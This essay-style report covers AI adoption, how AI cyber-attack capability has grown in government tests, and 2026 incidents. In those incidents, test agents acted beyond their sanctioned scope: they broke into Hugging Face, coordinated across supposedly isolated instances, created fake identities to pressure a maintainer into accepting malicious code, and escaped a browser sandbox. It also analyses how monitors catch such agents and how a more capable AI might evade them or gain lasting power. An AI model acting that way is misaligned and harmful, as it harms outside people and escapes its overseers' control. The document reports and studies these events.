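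Very large companies are more likely than smaller ones to use AI. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 50 to 60 percent of very large companies in the information, professional services and finance sectors used it last winter. The paper also found that firms that used AI more broadly tended to perform better commercially, but this may be because successful firms have more money to spend on AI.

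One reason most executives see no effect on productivity may be that AI speeds up only some of the steps in a job. If a new product takes twelve months and three of them go into writing software, an AI that triples the speed of programming brings the product out only two months earlier. The other nine months go into work such as deciding what to build, getting approval and finding customers. Factory owners similarly gained little when they bought an electric motor but kept the old drive shafts.

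These surveys may already be partly out of date, because Yotzov and colleagues published their results in February 2026, before developers released the year's strongest models. Still, executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of only 1.4 percent over the following three years. Firms may find it harder to predict what AI will do for them than to predict their own use of it, which they have become fairly good at. TechInformed describes a study by the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis in which just over 20 percent of firms in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did.

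### What the delay protects and what it costs

Slow adoption helps people keep control, but it also weakens them by leaving them without the tools that premise 5 relies on. An AI can't easily take over a company through software that the company never installed. People who still do the work themselves also know how to do it, so they can carry on if someone has to switch the AI off.

A simple model with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose tools let a person do three times as much as before, and an autonomous AI does four times as much as a person without tools. If a share p of equally large organizations uses the tools well, people on average do 1 + 2p times as much as they would without them.

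| Organizations that use AI well | Average output per person | The AI's lead over that average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 3.3 times |
| 25% | 1.5 | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 times |
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.3 times |

As more organizations adopt AI, the AI's lead shrinks, but the share of organizations it might control from inside grows from a tenth to all of them.

Which effect matters more depends mainly on whether the tools do what their users want. If they do, rapid adoption makes people safer. If the tools are copies of the AI people need protection from, and share its aims, adoption gives that AI access to more organizations, and the apparent gain in human ability may vanish when people most need it.

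The risk also depends on what people let the tools do. An AI that only answers an accountant's questions can mislead her, but one that makes payments could also empty the company's account. Organizations can therefore get some of the benefit at fairly low risk, and the two-thirds of firms that use AI only to assist people are roughly in that position. But the largest gains from electricity came when owners rebuilt their factories around it. If AI is similar, firms will get the largest gains only by handing over whole processes. It would then be difficult to return to the old way of working, as it was for the shipping company whose last human dispatchers had retired.

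### Why the average can mislead

Average AI use is the same in a country where every organization uses AI for a quarter of its work as in one where a quarter of organizations use it for everything and the rest don't use it at all. In the first country, every organization has some experience with AI and none depends on it completely. In the second, a quarter of organizations could hardly function without AI, and the rest would have to compete with them or regulate them using old tools.

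Actual adoption looks more like the second country. In October 2026, the median company in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI. The median among the top 1 percent of spenders was about $10,200 per employee, more than 600 times as much. Ramp's chief economist estimates, according to Inc. Russia, that about 1 percent of the companies in the sample account for 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the sample. Many of these companies are technology firms, financial firms and startups.

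AI developers are even further ahead. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of agents a day, or $48,000 over 20 working days, nearly 3,000 times what the median Ramp customer spent per employee. OpenAI's figure is at list prices and covers only researchers, so the true difference between the companies is smaller, but probably still enormous.

This lead may last if Cotra is right that the AI industry will automate its own work within a couple of years of being able to. She argues that the industry is lightly regulated and open to new technology, and that its companies are already trying to automate as much of their own research as they can. If a supplier is slow to automate, an AI company can take over the supplier's work. By the time AI can do everything the industry needs, earlier systems will already be doing much of the work, so adding the latest ones should be quick.

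Cotra's argument is persuasive for software and chip design, but less so for mines and power plants, where buying a slow supplier does not make its machines easier to replace and safety officials have to approve changes. Even if the argument holds only for software, AI companies could be years ahead of nearly everyone else in the work that makes AI more capable.

Such a lead is large when models improve quickly. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, as METR's recent estimates suggest, it doubles six times in two years. A government agency that takes two years to approve a new model would then be using one that can only handle tasks a sixty-fourth as long as the newest models can. Surveys would count the agency as a user of AI, even though it would be badly equipped to inspect what an AI developer was doing.

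Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. By early October 2026, about 41 percent of American businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent of those with fewer than 50, according to Willison's averages of recent Census surveys. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) reports a forecast by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, that by 2030 more than 80 percent of large firms will use AI, compared with about 45 percent of all firms. Large firms also own far more than small ones, so the share of the world's capital within AI's reach may soon be larger than the share of firms using AI suggests.

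AI use also varies by industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put it at 39.7 percent in the information sector, which includes software and media, and at about 14 percent in retail. A shop that adopts AI late loses some sales, but if the offices that supervise AI companies or protect the electricity grid adopt it late, they may face an autonomous AI without the tools to detect or stop it. A power plant, though, may be safer if it is slow to let AI operate its controls. People would be best protected if supervisors adopted AI early for inspections and the operators of essential machinery were slow to hand over control. The market encourages neither, because supervisors earn nothing by inspecting better and plant owners save on wages by automating.

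## Whether people equipped with AI can keep up with AI acting on its own

Supervisors who adopted the best tools early could still lose to an AI that acts without waiting for people. Grace expects autonomous AI to do best in fast-changing situations, and few change faster than a break-in to a computer network. Computer security also has the best measurements of such contests, because attackers and defenders both use AI and researchers can time both sides.

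Suppose an intruder gets into a hospital's network at two in the morning and needs three hours to reach the patient records. The hospital's monitoring software detects the intruder within ten minutes, but only a manager may disconnect the records, and she is asleep until seven. The intruder reaches the records at five, even though the software worked. If she had allowed the software to disconnect the records without her approval, it could have done so within ten minutes of the break-in, before the intruder reached them.

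The hospital requires approval before the software acts because the software makes mistakes. Suppose that, without approval, it would wrongly disconnect the records twice a month, at a cost of $50,000 each time, or $1.2 million a year. If a successful intrusion costs $10 million and happens every other year, the average loss is $5 million a year. Letting the software act alone pays for itself only if it prevents at least 24 percent of that loss. The attacker's AI doesn't need approval, since its mistakes do the attacker little harm.

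A slower defender can still win if attacks are expensive, or if she gets the strongest AI model before the attacker does.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

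AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the trend with shorter tasks. Like METR, AISI estimates a model's time horizon, but it uses the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time rather than half. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it lowered the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The research firm Lyptus, which tested models with the help of ten security professionals, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

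These tasks can no longer measure the best models. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI therefore built harder networks. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it and planted no way in. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

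On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, counts 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours.

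The test was easier than it sounds. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a setup error let the models start closer to their target than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against misuse. The network was small and had no real users. It ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to alarms.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can break into every well-protected organization or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

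In September, the security company Irregular reached a similar view in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which concluded that the model could endanger real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 52 percent on evasion, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was apparently much better than Sol at breaking in but hardly better at hiding, which helps defenders who monitor their systems.

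How much alarms help a company depends on when its staff look at them. A Zero Energy run that began at 6 p.m. and took the typical time would end at about 9:30 the next morning. Staff on duty all night would have many chances to interrupt it, but staff who first looked at the alarms at 8 a.m. would have less than an hour and a half to do so.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

Attackers have an advantage because one flaw may be enough to get in, while a defender has to repair them all. Suppose a network has 50 flaws and the defender's AI has a 95 percent chance of finding and repairing each one. The chance that it repairs all 50 is about 8 percent. Even at 99 percent per flaw, it is only about 60 percent.

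But the attacker still has to find a flaw that the defender missed. If both use the same model, the attacker's copy will probably overlook the same flaws as the defender's copy. Shared blind spots make copies of a model poor supervisors of one another, but here they would protect a defender who had searched as hard as the attacker.

Finding and repairing software flaws has become cheap. DARPA, the American military's research agency, finished a two-year contest in August 2025 in which seven teams built automatic systems to do both. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43, at $152 per repair. That left 27 flaws open, but those systems are more than a year older than the models that solved Zero Energy.

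Organizations also have to install the repairs, and they have been slow to do so. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of their critical flaws after a repair became available. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimated that attackers in 2023 first exploited a flaw an average of five days after the repair came out. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, but together they suggest that a typical organization was exposed for about 50 days.

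AI has probably shortened the attackers' five days. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own testing, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score at turning known flaws into working attacks. Yet even if attackers needed no time, the exposure would grow only from 50 days to 55. Faster repair could remove nearly all of it. Haigh advises organizations to repair internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. Many organizations wait because a faulty update can stop the business. Like the hospital, they must choose between responding quickly and checking the response first.

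Criminals now work fast enough that even a day's delay in responding is risky. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warned in November about ARTEX, a freely available tool that uses AI models to carry out intrusions with little human involvement. Some attacks went from first targeting an organization to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and people with little expertise could attack many organizations at once. The tool's developer withdrew it in October, but copies kept spreading. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* notes that the attacks trigger alerts but leave defenders little time to coordinate.

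By November, the American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools at federal, state and local agencies, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. People chose the targets, so the incidents are evidence of how fast AI can act, but not of what it would do with aims of its own. People also blame AI too readily. Banks, email services and air traffic control in the United States all had failures that month, but Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence that the tool had caused them.

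### Who gets the strongest model first

AI companies try to give defenders a head start. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities and shared it with selected companies through an alliance called Project Glasswing. In August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, days after delaying the release of GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Defenders needed the special version because ordinary models often refused to help them, since safeguards that stop an attacker can also stop someone testing her own network.

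Early access has not always gone to the organizations that most needed it. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that in the spring the National Security Agency could use Mythos Preview, but CISA, which helps protect civilian government networks, could not.

The head start lasts until somebody releases an equally good open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In July AISI found that the best open-weight models did about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lead of four to seven months lets defenders automate tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as attackers can with open models. That advantage helps, but many organizations take more than seven months to approve new software.

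Defenders don't always need the newest model. The UK government reports that when its teams used AI to search their own software for flaws, they found that the choice of model mattered less than how they used it. Engineers at AISI searched their own research platform with several models, and each model found weaknesses worth fixing.

Zero Energy suggests that this is not true of long attacks, since GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and its successor always did. A company that tested a similar network with GPT-5.6 Sol in August would have concluded that it was safe, and that conclusion would have been out of date within weeks.

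Early access also assumes that the danger begins when people outside the developer get hold of a model. But an AI could act on its own while its developer is still testing it, before any outside defender has seen it.

### The intrusions of July 2026

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated the intrusion, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI found only on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

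Hugging Face used an open-weight AI model from the Chinese company Z.ai in its defence, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. So defenders with AI noticed and responded before the attacking agents' owner knew what its agents were doing.

Later that month AISI had an incident of its own, described in its *Incident Report* (2026). It had set agents a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models, with open internet access and the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used program and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

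Nine of the ten runs used Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 of the 122 attempts. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The activity began on July 25. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI disclosed the activity on August 4, according to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026).

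| | Hugging Face intrusion | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned activity | July 11–13 | July 25–28 |
| Operator learns what its agents did | July 20 | July 28 |
| First disclosure | July 16, by Hugging Face | August 4, by AISI |
| Response | OpenAI contains the agents and later pauses some training for two weeks | AISI stops the runs, pauses its riskiest tests and resumes most testing around October 1 |

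Anthropic took longer to discover similar incidents. At the end of July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations during tests that went back to April. It later found a fourth case. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it. Anthropic then searched old transcripts, 9.2 million of which Claude reviewed closely, and found no other case as serious.

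These agents were trying to finish tasks people had given them in tests, and none appears to have been seeking power. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face mainly wanted to find out how the test scored them. AISI had accidentally told some of its agents that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope, and it cannot say how far they believed the people they deceived were real. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. An agent that only wants to finish a task can evidently do some of what a power-seeking agent would do.

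Such behaviour may be getting more common. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. According to The Next Web, GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent.

### How the owners and governments responded

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In late September, according to Reuters, it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The pauses were real sacrifices for a company in a race, but they lasted only weeks. Outsiders can't tell from the dates whether that was enough time,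 because it depends on what OpenAI changed.

Before resuming its riskiest tests, AISI restricted agents' access to the internet, began monitoring tests while they run, and reconsidered how it designs them (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not revisited that decision quickly enough as models improved.

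Governments have mostly relied on advice and voluntary promises. On September 29 six American technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. In December the FBI began a 90-day campaign to help organizations defend themselves against fast AI-driven intrusions (Otto, 2026, *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools*). Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would put AI at the top of the agenda when it leads the G20 in 2027, and that he hoped for a global agreement (The Jakarta Post, 2026, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*).

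### Whether this would work against a more capable AI

Once people found out what the agents were doing, they could stop them, which took AISI about an hour. AISI could do this because the agents ran on its own machines and none had tried to break out of their sealed-off environment. If an agent had copied itself to computers elsewhere, switching off the original would not have been enough. According to SecurityWeek, GPT-6 Astra broke out of a web browser's sealed-off environment during OpenAI's testing.

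It also helped that nobody depended on these agents. AISI lost some test results when it stopped the runs. The shipping company without human dispatchers would lose far more by switching off its AI on a suspicion, and might well wait for more proof.

Detection worked much less well. After the activity began, AISI took three days to detect it and OpenAI took nine. At the fastest speed the FBI reports, one agent could attempt 24 intrusions in three days, one after another, and 700 agents could attempt almost 17,000. Most would probably fail, but some might give the agents other computers to run on.

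AISI noticed its agents because they caused unusual traffic. An AI that understood what the monitors looked for would try to avoid causing any. Irregular's results suggest that models are not yet improving much at evading detection, but a defence that relies on this would fail without warning if models got better at evasion. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A more capable agent could approach thousands of maintainers and would need to persuade only one. It would also have the advantage in persuasion that AI already has in text chats.

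Faster detection means letting software monitor AI and block its actions without asking a person. This is easy in a test, where wrongly blocking an action wastes a few minutes, but the same mistake would do far more harm in workplaces such as hospitals and banks, where AI will do most of its work. The monitoring software may also be a copy of the model it watches. AISI's agents used what another agent had left for them although nobody had told them to cooperate, so a defender would be unwise to assume that a copy will always report the model it monitors.

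People can sometimes slow an attack down instead of reacting faster. If a bank holds every transfer above $1 million for 24 hours, an intruder who breaks in within three hours still has to stay undetected for another day before the money moves. Requiring a second person to approve the transfer by telephone gives the bank another chance to catch the theft. Backups that no networked computer can alter let a hospital recover lost records, though they can't make stolen records secret again.

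Many of the things an AI would need for lasting power already involve such delays. Buying land takes weeks and building a power plant takes years, so a defender loses almost nothing by taking a day to consult her own AI and think about its answer. Premise 5 is much more plausible here than in computer security, as long as she can trust that answer. But the land registry, the bank and the power company all keep their records on computers, and an AI that could alter those records unnoticed would not have to wait for the slower procedures.
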